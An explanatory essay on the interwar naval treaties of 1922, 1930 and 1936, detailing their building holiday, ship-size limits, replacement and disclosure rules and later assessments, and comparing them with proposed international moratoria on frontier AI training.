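# The battleship building holiday and ship-size limits of the interwar naval treaties, and what they suggest about pausing AI training

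## The naval race after 1916 and the treaties that followed

The interwar naval treaties were agreements that the leading naval powers signed between 1922 and 1936 to limit the number, size and guns of their warships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 bound the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. It fixed the relative size of their battle fleets, required them to scrap dozens of ships and began a building holiday, a fixed period in which no power could lay down (formally begin building) a new capital ship, apart from listed exceptions. The London treaty of 1930 prolonged the holiday and extended the limits to smaller ships. A second London treaty, in 1936, dropped the limits on fleet totals and kept little more than limits on individual ships.

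### Capital ships as the measure of a navy

Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers, which carried the heaviest guns afloat. A battlecruiser was similar to a battleship in size and cost, but it gave up some armour for a longer hull, much more engine power and higher speed. The 1922 treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns of more than 8 inches in calibre.

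No smaller ship was likely to survive a gun battle with a battleship, so naval planners assumed that the side with the stronger battle line would control the sea and that its cruisers and destroyers could then operate behind that line. The General Board, the US Navy's senior advisory body, took capital ships as the ultimate measure of naval power, according to an account from Kansas State University. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, reasoned similarly in a telegram of November 1921, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. His experts had advised him to count the tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers, and he thought the powers could agree on lighter craft afterwards, in proportion.

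The First World War had given people reasons to doubt this. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the naval conferences, German submarines had ravaged British merchant shipping, the battle fleets had met in only one large clash, which was fought off Jutland in 1916 and was indecisive, and the American airman Billy Mitchell was insisting that bombs could sink battleships. But in Washington, the news of Jutland helped to overcome opposition in the House of Representatives to a large battleship programme.

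### What the three navies were building

President Woodrow Wilson signed that programme into law on 29 August 1916. It called for ten battleships, six battlecruisers and more than a hundred smaller vessels, and Wilson wanted the result to be "incomparably the greatest navy in the world". After the United States entered the war in 1917, the navy put the battleships aside to build small ships against German submarines. It resumed work on them after the war, and in 1919 Wilson asked for another sixteen capital ships. John Maurer of the Naval War College writes in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* that Wilson kept building in peacetime because he thought the country must either join the League of Nations or arm itself for a world without one. By November 1921 the navy had finished one capital ship of the 1916 programme, the battleship *Maryland*, and had fifteen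 more under construction.

Japan was working towards an "eight-eight fleet" of eight modern battleships and eight modern battlecruisers. The idea dated from 1907, but the Diet, Japan's parliament, funded it in stages. In 1917 it authorised three more battleships in response to the American act, and in 1920 it accepted a plan to complete the whole fleet by 1927. The first two ships of the new generation, *Nagato* and *Mutsu*, carried 16-inch guns, and the last four would have carried 18-inch guns. According to Maurer, the fleet was meant to deter the Americans from entering the western Pacific, which would leave Japan free to pursue its aims on the Asian mainland.

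Britain came out of the war with the largest navy and very little money. Most of its battleships predated the lessons of Jutland, and the main exception among its big ships was the battlecruiser *Hood*. To match the new American and Japanese ships, the Royal Navy designed four battlecruisers of about 48,400 tons with 16-inch guns and planned four battleships of about the same size with 18-inch guns. Admiral David Beatty, the professional head of the navy, vowed to resign rather than surrender supremacy at sea to the Americans. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, also wanted to keep that supremacy but feared a building race. In December 1920 he told colleagues that deciding to compete with the United States in shipbuilding would be the biggest decision since 1914, and conceivably bigger than the one made then.

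Battleships were also growing quickly. In 1907, Japanese planners had envisioned battleships of 20,000 tons. The six American *South Dakota*-class battleships begun in 1920 would have displaced 43,200 tons. The newest ships so outclassed those from five years earlier that Japanese planners began to write off their older ships and count *Nagato* as the first of a new eight. A navy could therefore fall behind simply because a rival had started building a better ship.

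### Hughes names the ships

The American Congress pressed for a halt to naval building as much as any foreign government did. Senator William Borah of Idaho introduced a resolution calling on the president to invite Britain and Japan to negotiate cuts in naval building, and Congress passed it by a large majority. Warren Harding, who had become president in March 1921, had campaigned for a big navy and gave way reluctantly. A month before the conference, he told a friendly journalist off the record that he would talk sweetly to the other powers at first, but that the United States would race them if they refused to agree.

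The U.S. Navy's General Board proposed that the three powers keep building until the American and British battle fleets reached 1,000,000 tons each and the Japanese fleet 600,000. Hughes instead worked in secret with a few advisers on a plan to stop building at once.

The conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. The delegates expected a speech of welcome from Hughes, but he used it to propose an end to the building competition. He reminded them that the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had produced only resolutions on armaments, and argued that the powers could not regulate the competition while it went on, because one programme always led to another. He said there was "only one adequate way out and that is to end it now", then listed the ships each navy should give up. The figures below come from Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921); the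 tonnage of new ships is what they would have displaced when complete.

| Power | New ships to abandon | Tons | Older ships to scrap | Tons | Total tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 227,740 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 | 172,000 | 19 | 411,375 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,100 | 10 | 159,828 | 448,928 |

Together this came to almost 1.9 million tons. Japan would also drop eight ships that it had planned but not begun. The Spectator (1921) reported that Britain would keep 22 capital ships, the United States 18 and Japan 10. For the next ten years, no power would build a capital ship except to replace one lost by accident. Later replacements could not exceed 35,000 tons per ship, or a total of 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan.

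The three navies gave up different kinds of tonnage. Nearly three quarters of the American tonnage was in unfinished ships, on which the government had already spent more than $330 million. About 70 per cent of the British tonnage was in older ships, some of which the navy had already scrapped. A critical article, Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), dismissed most of the older vessels on all sides as too slow or too weakly armed to fight in a modern fleet. According to the article, some American officers had wanted for years to be rid of nearly all the old American battleships on the list. This criticism is fair for the fleets of 1921, but it does not apply to the new ships, which were driving the race.

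Hughes also proposed tonnage limits for smaller ships. Each of the two largest navies could have 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan could have 270,000, with similar proportions for submarines and aircraft carriers. He proposed no limit on naval aircraft, because a country could too easily adapt commercial aircraft for naval use. The negotiators kept only the limit on carriers, and they raised it.

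### What each power wanted

The United States wanted a fleet equal to Britain's and clearly larger than Japan's. It also wanted a common policy on China and an end to the alliance between Britain and Japan, which dated from 1902 and raised the prospect of fighting both at once.

Britain wanted to avoid a race that it expected to lose, so it was ready to accept equality with the Americans in capital ships, a large concession for a country that had long insisted on having the strongest navy in the world. But it refused the American ceiling on cruisers, because the Royal Navy held that it needed 70 of them to guard the empire's trade routes. British delegates also tried to ban submarines altogether but failed, chiefly because France objected.

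Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) recounts that Japan's navy had calculated it needed 70 per cent of the strength of the American or British navy to win a battle in its home waters. Hughes offered 60. In his telegram he said even this was generous, since Japan's existing strength was closer to 50 per cent. That figure counted unfinished ships in proportion to how complete they were, and the United States had more than twice as many of them as Japan. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief Japanese delegate, also wanted to save *Mutsu*, which had just entered service and had been paid for partly by schoolchildren. He eventually accepted 60 per cent, kept *Mutsu*, and got in return a promise that Britain and the United States would not fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific. The critic of April 1922 thought that the bases had been the Japanese aim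 all along and the quarrel over percentages "a cloud of dust". Maurer, too, judges that the exchange left Japan dominant in the western Pacific, but he adds that Hughes gave up little, since Congress would not have paid for big bases at Guam and in the Philippines anyway. American code-breakers also helped by reading Japanese cables, which confirmed press reports of what Tokyo would need to accept the ratio.

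France was concerned about Germany. Its prime minister, Aristide Briand, would not discuss limits on armies, and his delegation wanted a navy that could bring troops safely across the Mediterranean from French Africa. In December the French accepted 175,000 tons of capital ships, about a third of the American figure, but refused to apply the same proportion to cruisers and submarines. Italy's main demand was equality with France, which it got in capital ships.

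### From Washington to the end of the limits

The five powers signed the Washington treaty on 6 February 1922, and it came into force in August 1923.

- June to August 1927: the United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva to extend the limits to cruisers and other smaller warships. France and Italy stayed away, as Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, note. The British wanted many small cruisers, the Americans wanted fewer and larger ones, and the conference broke up without a treaty.
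- 22 April 1930: the five powers signed the first London treaty. It added five years to the building holiday, and the three largest navies accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy declined that part.
- December 1934: Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required of any power that wished to leave.
- 1935: Britain agreed that Germany, which the peace treaty of 1919 had restricted to a handful of small armoured ships, could build up to 35 per cent of British naval strength. Germany had laid down a new battleship even before the two governments signed, according to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019).
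- 15 January 1936: the Japanese delegates walked out of a second conference in London, after Britain and the United States had refused them equality.
- March 1936: Britain, the United States and France signed the second London treaty. It kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships and provisionally cut their guns from 16 inches to 14. It also contained escalator clauses, which let the parties exceed a limit once another power had built beyond it.
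- 31 December 1936: the Washington and first London treaties expired, and with them the building holiday and the limits on total tonnage in each fleet. The size limits of the second London treaty lasted, with changes, until the Second World War began in 1939.

### Halting ships and halting models

The comparison with artificial intelligence needs a few terms. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, and training is the computation that sets those numbers, mostly by processing large amounts of data. Frontier training creates a new model at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Post-training is further training that improves or redirects a model after its main training run. Inference means running a finished model to get answers or actions from it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is usually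 measured in total FLOP, much as a ship's size was measured in tons.

A training moratorium is an agreed halt to training AI models above a set size, either for a fixed period or until some condition is met. People compare it with the building holiday because both forbid new units but leave existing ones in use. During the holiday, navies could not lay down new battleships, but they could keep sailing, repairing and, within limits, improving the ones they had. A moratorium would likewise stop companies from training new frontier models while letting them run their existing models and sell access to them.

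## The rules: ratios, the building holiday, size limits and replacement

The Washington treaty limited navies in two ways. A quantitative limit caps the number of ships, or their total tonnage, that a power may have in a class. A qualitative limit caps the features of each ship, such as its displacement or the calibre of its guns. The treaty added a building holiday to these limits. More than half of the official British text, HM Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), consists of lists of ships, scrapping procedures and dates, and much of the treaty's practical effect depended on them.

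### Fleet totals

The treaty named the capital ships that each power could keep, and it capped the tonnage that could later replace them.

| Power | Ships kept | Their tonnage | Ceiling on replacement tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 |

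The ceilings for the three largest navies were in the ratio 5 to 5 to 3, and France and Italy each got a third of the top figure. After the bargain over *Mutsu*, the three largest navies' ceilings were 5 per cent higher than Hughes had proposed. In return for that ship, according to Naval Gazing, the United States could finish two battleships that were more than 90 per cent complete. Britain had none under construction, so it could build two from scratch. Once the new ships were ready, the Americans had to scrap two older battleships and the British four.

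The fleets of the 1920s did not match the ratio exactly. After these exchanges the United States would have 525,850 tons, Britain 558,950 and Japan 301,320, or 57 per cent of the American figure. Hughes had planned from the start to give Britain extra tonnage because it had stopped building earlier than the others. The fleets would not reach 5 to 5 to 3 until 1942, when the last replacements were due.

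The conference based the ratio on the approximate strength of the navies as they stood. Salmond (1922), the judge who signed the treaty for New Zealand, considered two alternatives in his report, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*. A ratio based on each country's need for naval defence would have given Britain a larger navy than the United States, while one based on what each could afford would have given the United States the larger navy. Existing strength was much easier to measure than need, but using it meant that the ranking of 1921 would hold for fifteen years, whatever happened to the powers' needs or incomes.

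### How large a single ship could be

No power could build or acquire a capital ship of more than 35,000 tons, or arm one with guns of more than 16 inches. The tonnage cap was about a fifth below the displacement of the American *South Dakota* class and more than a quarter below that of the British battlecruisers planned in 1921. Britain could keep *Hood*, which at 41,200 tons was the only ship on the lists above the cap. The limits also applied to warships that a power's shipyards built for foreign customers, and no power could sell or give a warship to another navy.

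A cap in tons needs an agreed way of weighing, because a ship becomes much heavier when it takes on fuel. The treaty used standard displacement, which is the weight of the ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea". This included ammunition, provisions, stores and fresh water for the crew, but not fuel or reserve feed water, the spare water for the boilers. The treaty used the English ton of 2,240 pounds.

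The definition was artificial, because a ship without fuel is not ready for sea. The obvious alternative was to count some fraction of the fuel and other supplies. According to Naval Gazing, the Americans objected that their ships had to cross the Pacific, while Italian ships, for example, only had to cross the Mediterranean. Counting fuel would have left an American ship of a given treaty size with less weight for guns and armour. Leaving it out reduced this handicap but did not remove it, since a long-range ship still needs a bigger hull to hold its fuel. Ships already in service kept the ratings their own navies had given them, so the tonnages in the table above were not all measured the same way.

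Navies could also have evaded the cap on new ships by rebuilding old ones, so the treaty restricted rebuilding. A power could add up to 3,000 tons to an existing capital ship, but only to protect it against aircraft and submarines. It could thicken the deck armour and add bulges, compartments along the hull below the waterline that absorb the blast of a torpedo. The United States, Britain and Japan could not alter a ship's side armour or the calibre, number or general type of mounting of its main guns, although Britain could finish work it had already begun on the armour of *Renown*. France and Italy could thicken their ships' armour and fit guns of up to 16 inches, within the same weight allowance.

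### Carriers, cruisers and smaller ships

Aircraft carriers had their own total tonnage limits: 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. A carrier could displace up to 27,000 tons, but each power could have two of up to 33,000 tons if it stayed within its total. It could convert these two from capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. Carriers could not have guns over 8 inches, and a carrier with any guns over 6 inches could have at most ten guns (eight on the larger type), not counting anti-aircraft guns. Naval Gazing explains the gun rule as a way to stop a power from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier.

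The building holiday did not apply to carriers. The treaty classed every carrier in existence or under construction in November 1921 as experimental, so a navy could replace it at any age. The treaty also left carriers of 10,000 tons or less out of the tonnage totals.

Other warships could displace up to 10,000 tons and have guns of up to 8 inches. The negotiators took these figures from the British *Hawkins* class of cruisers, according to Naval Gazing. They failed to agree on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so each power could build as many of these as it could pay for. All five navies used that freedom to build cruisers.

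The treaty did not limit aircraft, which Salmond regretted. He thought it was open to criticism for limiting the battleship but not "the most formidable enemy which that ship may have to encounter".

### Scrapping

The powers had to get rid of their surplus ships in two stages, counted from the treaty's entry into force on 17 August 1923. Within six months, a navy had to make each ship incapable of fighting. It had to remove or destroy the ship's guns, ammunition, torpedoes, range-finders and wireless, and either its engines or its side armour and conning tower, the armoured post from which officers controlled the ship in battle. Within eighteen months, by February 1925, the navy had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it permanently into a gunnery target. Each power could keep only one capital ship as a target at a time.

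The same two stages applied whenever a new ship later replaced an old one. The navy had to start disarming the old ship by the day it completed the new one. If the new ship was late, disarmament still had to begin within four years of laying the new ship's keel, so a navy could not keep both ships by building slowly. Except for the carrier conversions, no power could turn a scrapped ship back into a warship, even in wartime.

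### Pacific bases and the exchange of information

The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to freeze their fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific. They could replace worn-out equipment, but could not build new bases or fortifications, expand repair facilities or strengthen coastal defences. For the United States, the freeze covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutian Islands but not Hawaii. For Japan, it covered outlying islands such as Formosa, the Bonins and the Kuriles but not the main islands. For Britain, it covered Hong Kong and the island possessions east of longitude 110°E, apart from Australia, New Zealand and the islands off Canada. Singapore, at about 104°E, was not covered. Salmond explained that a base close to a rival's territory would have reduced the effective distance between the two countries. The freeze therefore protected the agreement on ships, since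 a fleet's strength in distant waters depends partly on where it can refuel and repair.

Each power had to inform the others promptly about every new capital ship or carrier that it built as a replacement. It had to report:

- which old ship the new one would replace
- when the government authorised the ship, laid its keel and completed it
- its standard displacement, length, beam and draught, both as planned and as completed

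The list did not include guns, armour or speed. The treaty also gave the powers no right to inspect one another's ships or dockyards, so each had to trust the others' declared tonnage or estimate it.

### The holiday clause

Salmond reported that the conference changed the ten-year "naval holiday" in Hughes's plan into a schedule of replacements with fixed dates. Under the replacement rules, there was still a ten-year wait, and no power could lay the keel of a capital ship until ten years after 12 November 1921, the day of Hughes's speech. The holiday therefore had a little over eight years left when the treaty came into force.

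The clause had three exceptions:

- Britain could build its two new ships at once.
- France and Italy could each lay down 35,000 tons in 1927, 1929 and 1931. They could divide their tonnage among as many ships as they liked, provided that none exceeded 35,000 tons.
- Any power could immediately replace a ship lost by accident, within the normal limits on size and total tonnage.

The two American battleships needed no exception because work on them had begun before the conference. The treaty did not forbid designing new battleships, or developing guns and armour for them, during the holiday.

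### Replacement, and the case of *Kongo*

Replacement tonnage meant new ships that a power could build only in place of old ones. A navy could replace a capital ship twenty years after its completion and could lay the successor's keel after seventeen. If every new ship displaced the full 35,000 tons, Britain and the United States could eventually have fifteen ships each under their 525,000-ton ceilings, and Japan could have nine under its ceiling of 315,000. The treaty's year-by-year tables show the same numbers for 1942. By then the British fleet would have shrunk from 22 ships to 15, because the new ships were larger than most of the old ones. Britain would even have scrapped its two newest battleships that year, at the age of 17, to make room.

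The Japanese battlecruiser *Kongo* shows how the rules worked together. Japan's replacement table, reproduced by the online archive ibiblio, gives the ship's age in 1934 as 21, so Japan must have completed it in 1913. Under the age rule alone, Japan could have begun a successor in 1930 and retired *Kongo* in 1933. But the holiday barred Japan from laying a keel before 12 November 1931, which delayed the successor by about a year. Under the table, Japan was to lay down its first new ship in the last seven weeks of 1931 and complete it in 1934, when it would scrap *Kongo*.

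The London treaty of 1930 then barred navies from laying keels for replacement ships from 1931 to 1936 inclusive. Japan therefore could not begin *Kongo*'s successor before 1 January 1937, seven years later than the age rule allowed. If construction took three years, *Kongo* would have been 26 or 27 when it retired. In such cases, the 1930 treaty let a navy keep the old ship until it was replaced, without losing the right to replace it later.

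The same calculation for the other ships suggests that the original holiday delayed few replacements. Going by the ages in the American table, also on ibiblio, the United States completed *Florida* and *Utah* in 1911 and *Wyoming* and *Arkansas* in 1912. Without the holiday, it could have begun to replace them in 1928 and 1929. Britain's oldest battleships, apart from the four it was to scrap in exchange for its two new ones, dated from 1914, so the age rule would have kept it from starting replacements until 1931 anyway. The age rule and the ban on enlarging the fleet were the main limits on building in the 1920s, though the powers might have settled on a different age rule if they had not also agreed on a holiday.

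The 1930 extension of the building holiday mattered far more. Under the 1922 replacement tables, the United States and Britain would each have laid down ten battleships between 1931 and 1936, and Japan six. At 35,000 tons each, those 26 ships would have totaled 910,000 tons.

### The London treaty of 1930

The second treaty, which NavWeaps reproduces as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the holiday and required the three largest navies to dispose of nine more capital ships: five British, three American and one Japanese. That reduced the fleets to 15, 15 and 9, the numbers the Washington tables had set for 1942. Each navy could keep one surplus ship for training, after removing part of the ship's main armament, much of its side armour, and enough boilers to limit it to 18 knots.

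France and Italy could still build the tonnage due to them in 1927 and 1929. The longer holiday hardly bound them in law, because the treaty applied to each of them only once it had ratified. Both ratified on 6 November 1936, eight weeks before the treaty expired, according to UK Parliament's *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, an official record.

The main addition was a set of limits on the totals for smaller ships, which only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted. The limits covered completed ships and applied at the end of 1936. The treaty classed cruisers with guns of more than 6.1 inches and up to 8 inches as heavy, and those with guns of 6.1 inches or less as light.

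| Class | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (number) | 18 | 15 | 12 | 67% |
| Heavy cruisers (tons) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (tons) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (tons) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (tons) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Across all these classes, Japan's tonnage came to almost exactly 70 per cent of the American total, the share its navy had wanted for battleships in 1921. Britain got fewer heavy cruisers than the United States but many more tons of light ones, which suited a navy that wanted many ships to patrol trade routes.

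The Americans also agreed to build their last three heavy cruisers slowly. They could not complete the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. The United States would therefore have at most sixteen heavy cruisers to Japan's twelve while the treaty lasted. It could also replace any of the three with light cruisers, at 15,166 tons for each ship replaced.

The treaty closed the gap in the carrier rules by counting carriers of any size, and it capped most submarines at 2,000 tons. It also introduced replacement ages for the smaller classes, such as 13 years for submarines and 20 for newer cruisers. Each power now had to report every new ship in these classes within a month of laying it down and again within a month of completing it. Ships of up to 600 tons remained exempt, as did slow, lightly armed ships of up to 2,000 tons.

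### The London treaty of 1936

The third treaty, which NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces, set qualitative limits, such as maximum ship size, but a signatory could build as many battleships as it wanted. The treaty's only other provisions were an exchange of information and several escape clauses.

The new treaty cut the limit on battleship guns from 16 inches to 14, provided that every power that had signed the Washington treaty accepted the cut by the time the new treaty came into force, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest. Otherwise the limit would go back to 16 inches. The treaty also lowered the limit on carrier displacement to 23,000 tons.

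Until 1943, the treaty also barred signatories from laying down any heavy cruiser, any light cruiser of more than 8,000 tons or any capital ship of less than 17,500 tons. Apart from carriers and auxiliary vessels, this ruled out every new surface warship between 8,000 and 17,500 tons. A navy could not build a ship just large enough to outclass all existing cruisers and call it a small battleship.

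The 1936 rules on information were much stricter than before. In 1922 a power had only to report its new ships promptly. Now each signatory had to send the others its building programme in the first four months of every year. At least four months before laying any keel, it also had to send them the ship's planned displacement, dimensions, engine power, speed and armament. If it made an important change to the design before work began, it had to report the change and wait another four months. The wait would give its rivals time to respond before construction started. The rules still relied on declarations, and the treaty again did not provide for inspections.

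The treaty was meant to take effect on 1 January 1937, the day after the older treaties expired, but it came into force on 29 July, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. The signatories had foreseen a delay and agreed to keep reporting new ships to one another in the meantime, until 1 July at the latest.

### The three treaties side by side

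| Rule | Washington, 1922 | London, 1930 | London, 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | The same five, but only the first three for limits on smaller fleets | United States, Britain, France |
| Capital-ship totals | 525,000 / 525,000 / 315,000 / 175,000 / 175,000 tons | Same ceilings; nine more ships to go | None |
| New capital ships | None before 12 November 1931, with exceptions | None from 1931 to 1936, except some French and Italian tonnage | Any number, but none under 17,500 tons before 1943 |
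| Largest capital ship | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | Same | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns (16 if a Washington power held out) |
| Carriers | 135,000 / 135,000 / 81,000 / 60,000 / 60,000 tons; normally 27,000 tons each | Same, but counting small carriers | No totals; 23,000 tons each |
| Heavy cruisers | Any number; 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 18 / 15 / 12 for the United States, Britain and Japan | No new ones before 1943 |
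| Other cruisers, destroyers, submarines | Any number | Tonnage totals for the same three powers | Any number, with limits on size |
| Notice of new ships | Prompt reports on capital ships and carriers | Also reports on smaller ships within a month | Yearly programme, and details four months before any keel |
| Planned expiry | End of 1936, or later if nobody gave notice | End of 1936 | End of 1942 |

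### Ending or exceeding the limits

The Washington treaty would stay in force until one of its five powers ended it by giving two years' notice, but it could not end before 31 December 1936. To end it on that date, a power had to give notice by the last day of 1934. Notice from one power ended the treaty for all five and required them to meet within a year.

Before that date, a power that felt less secure because of a change in circumstances could call a conference, but it could not exceed the limits unless the others agreed. A power at war, however, could suspend most of its obligations if it judged that the war affected its naval defence. The others would then consult, and if they could not agree on changes, any of them could suspend its own obligations. Salmond admitted that the treaty would do little to restrain countries already at war. He thought its main purpose was to save money in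 peacetime, and that it restricted only the weapons a country could prepare before a war.

The 1930 treaty added an escalator clause for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The United States, Britain or Japan could exceed the treaty's totals if it thought that new construction by any other power materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much it meant to build and why, but it did not need their consent. The other two could then increase their own totals in proportion. The clause did not apply to battleships, so a new French or German battleship gave no one a right to break the holiday.

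The 1936 treaty allowed exceptions in more cases. If a non-signatory authorised or built a capital ship, carrier or submarine beyond the treaty's limits, any signatory could depart from them as far as it thought its security required, after notifying the others and consulting them for three months. A separate clause let a signatory resume building larger cruisers, without waiting for consultation, if any power's cruiser construction threatened its security.

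If circumstances changed in other ways, a signatory could enlarge that year's building programme after a similar three-month wait, but only within the size limits. It could not cite another signatory's construction within those limits as the reason. The treaty gave no right to withdraw before the end of 1942.

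## Three readings of the treaties and the lesson each draws for AI

People argued about these rules before they took effect, and opinion has swung several times since. The historian Ernest May traced the swings in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's essay collection *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). In the 1920s, commentators cited the conference as proof that a bold offer could bring disarmament, and they criticized later negotiators for lacking Hughes's courage. Naval officers had objected from the start that a country should size its navy to the threats it faces, regardless of its budget or what its voters want. More people came to agree with them in the 1930s, when the powers went back to building battleships, and the conference became a stock example of wishful thinking.

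Harold and Margaret Sprout, who published the first serious history of the conference in 1940, gave both sides an argument. They wrote that the conference had prevented an arms race but had also raised false hopes, which the democracies were slow to give up. Early in the Cold War, sceptics of international control over nuclear weapons cited the naval treaties to show that any agreement needed strict enforcement. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) compared the agreements made between the wars and concluded that they could provide "historical precedent for nearly any sophisticated argument".

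Writers on AI now cite the treaties too. Some think the treaties worked until Japan left. Others think they held back the countries that complied and helped the one that left. A third view is that politics and relative power decided what the navies built, and the treaties only recorded the result. Several authors hold more than one of these views.

### The treaties worked until Japan left

Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, said the Washington conference had been "of absolute unmixed benefit to mankind", according to The National Interest. Few people would go that far today. Modern defenders of the treaties start by asking what the negotiators were trying to achieve.

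Michael Ellis, a former civil servant, defends the Washington treaty in the Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025). He thinks people call it a failure because the Second World War happened, and that blaming its negotiators for that war makes no more sense than blaming the First on the International Telegraph Convention of 1865. The treaty covered tonnages and guns, with a narrow goal, rules for measuring whether each power met it, and a limited term, whereas the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 tried to outlaw war. Ellis argues that, judged by that narrow goal, the negotiators got what they wanted, since the powers "avoided a ruinously costly arms race" and kept fleets strong enough that no rival could attack them with impunity.

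Ellis draws on *Warships After Washington*, a study of the five fleets by the naval historian John Jordan. Unlike many earlier writers, Jordan does not think the treaty was disastrous for any of the countries, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review*. Ellis accepts that all the powers cheated, especially on the 10,000-ton limit for cruisers, but he considers much of this legalistic rule-bending. No power built more capital ships than its allotment, and none gained a class of illegal ships good enough to upset the balance.

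*Naval Arms Control Wins* (Hoffman 1991) makes a bolder version of the case. Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps major who taught history at the US Naval Academy, was writing for a navy whose leaders rejected any limits at sea. He wanted them to consider a deal with the Soviet Union under which each side would scrap most of its attack submarines and keep perhaps 40. To argue for this, he had to address the belief that the interwar treaties had been a disaster for the United States.

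Hoffman compared the fleets that existed under the treaties with those that would have existed without them. Congress and the British cabinet had begun cutting naval spending before the conference met, so he concluded that the American and British navies would have been no bigger without treaties. Japan did want to build, so the treaties mainly restrained the country that the United States would later fight. He also thought the Americans had not given up a commanding lead. He estimated that without a treaty Japan's strength in capital ships would have been 55 per cent of the American figure, close to the 60 per cent it received.

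Hoffman had answers to the usual complaints:

- Critics cite the *Yamato*, a Japanese battleship of 72,000 tons, as a gross violation. Japan began to design it in 1934 but did not lay its keel until 1937, when the limits had expired.
- Japan did understate the size of its cruisers, but he found no sign that the extra weight changed the outcome of any battle.
- The cruiser race of the 1920s came from the lack of a limit on cruisers, which to Hoffman was an argument for a wider treaty.

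He also saw an unplanned benefit. All three navies would have preferred to spend their money on battleships, and the holiday pushed them towards aircraft carriers, which proved far more useful in the war.

Japanese writers after 1945 came to a similar conclusion. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, they held that Japan had prospered and grown in relative strength while the limits lasted, and that it might even have avoided war if its political leaders had stood up to the admirals and generals.

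Some proposals to limit AI cite the treaty for narrower reasons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites it because it set numerical limits, such as those on displacement and gun calibre, on technology that nobody had yet developed. An agreement on frontier training would have to do the same, since it would restrict models that do not exist yet. The paper also looks at the exit clause, which required a power to give notice but no reason. People who think the treaty worked count the manner of Japan's departure in its favour, because Japan gave the required notice and its rivals knew two years ahead when the limits would end.

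Other proposals borrow a drafting technique from the naval treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), centres on a coalition led by the United States and China. A similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This second draft describes its mechanisms as "grounded in historical precedent". Its notes to *Article IV*, which covers AI training, point out that the Washington treaty listed the ships to be scrapped by name, in a table.

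In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI says that governments have done the things in the proposed treaty before "to some extent", but warns against concluding that the treaty as a whole would be normal or easy. This modest claim depends on only part of Hoffman's history being right. If rival governments once stopped building the weapon they cared about most, and kept to the agreement for over a decade, then a halt to frontier training is at least the kind of thing governments can agree to.

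### The limits hurt the powers that kept them

Samuel Eliot Morison, a rear admiral who wrote a widely read history of the US Navy in the Second World War, thought the treaties were a delusion. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, he blamed them for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless, so that Americans died retaking them. He believed the navy would have been better prepared if the United States had never signed a naval treaty. In their introduction, Goldstein and Maurer similarly say they think the arms control regime kept Britain and the United States from rearming quickly enough in the 1930s.

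It is not obvious how a limit on ships could do this, since both countries built far less than the limit allowed. Matthew Costlow, a former Pentagon official at the National Institute for Public Policy, argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* (2022) that each agreement held back building by leading people to expect another. Congress did not want to pay for ships that the next treaty might require it to scrap. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, thought it unwise to ask for carriers and aircraft while politicians were hoping for deep cuts. American leaders also worried that building even up to the treaty limits might provoke a race, but Japan did not show similar restraint.

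By the time the two countries began to rearm in earnest, Japan had a head start that its leaders knew would not last. In a September 1941 document that Costlow quotes, the Japanese government warned that the American navy would surpass Japan's after the following autumn, which gave Japan a reason to attack soon. Costlow thinks the treaties contributed significantly to the conditions in which deterrence failed, though he does not say they caused the war.

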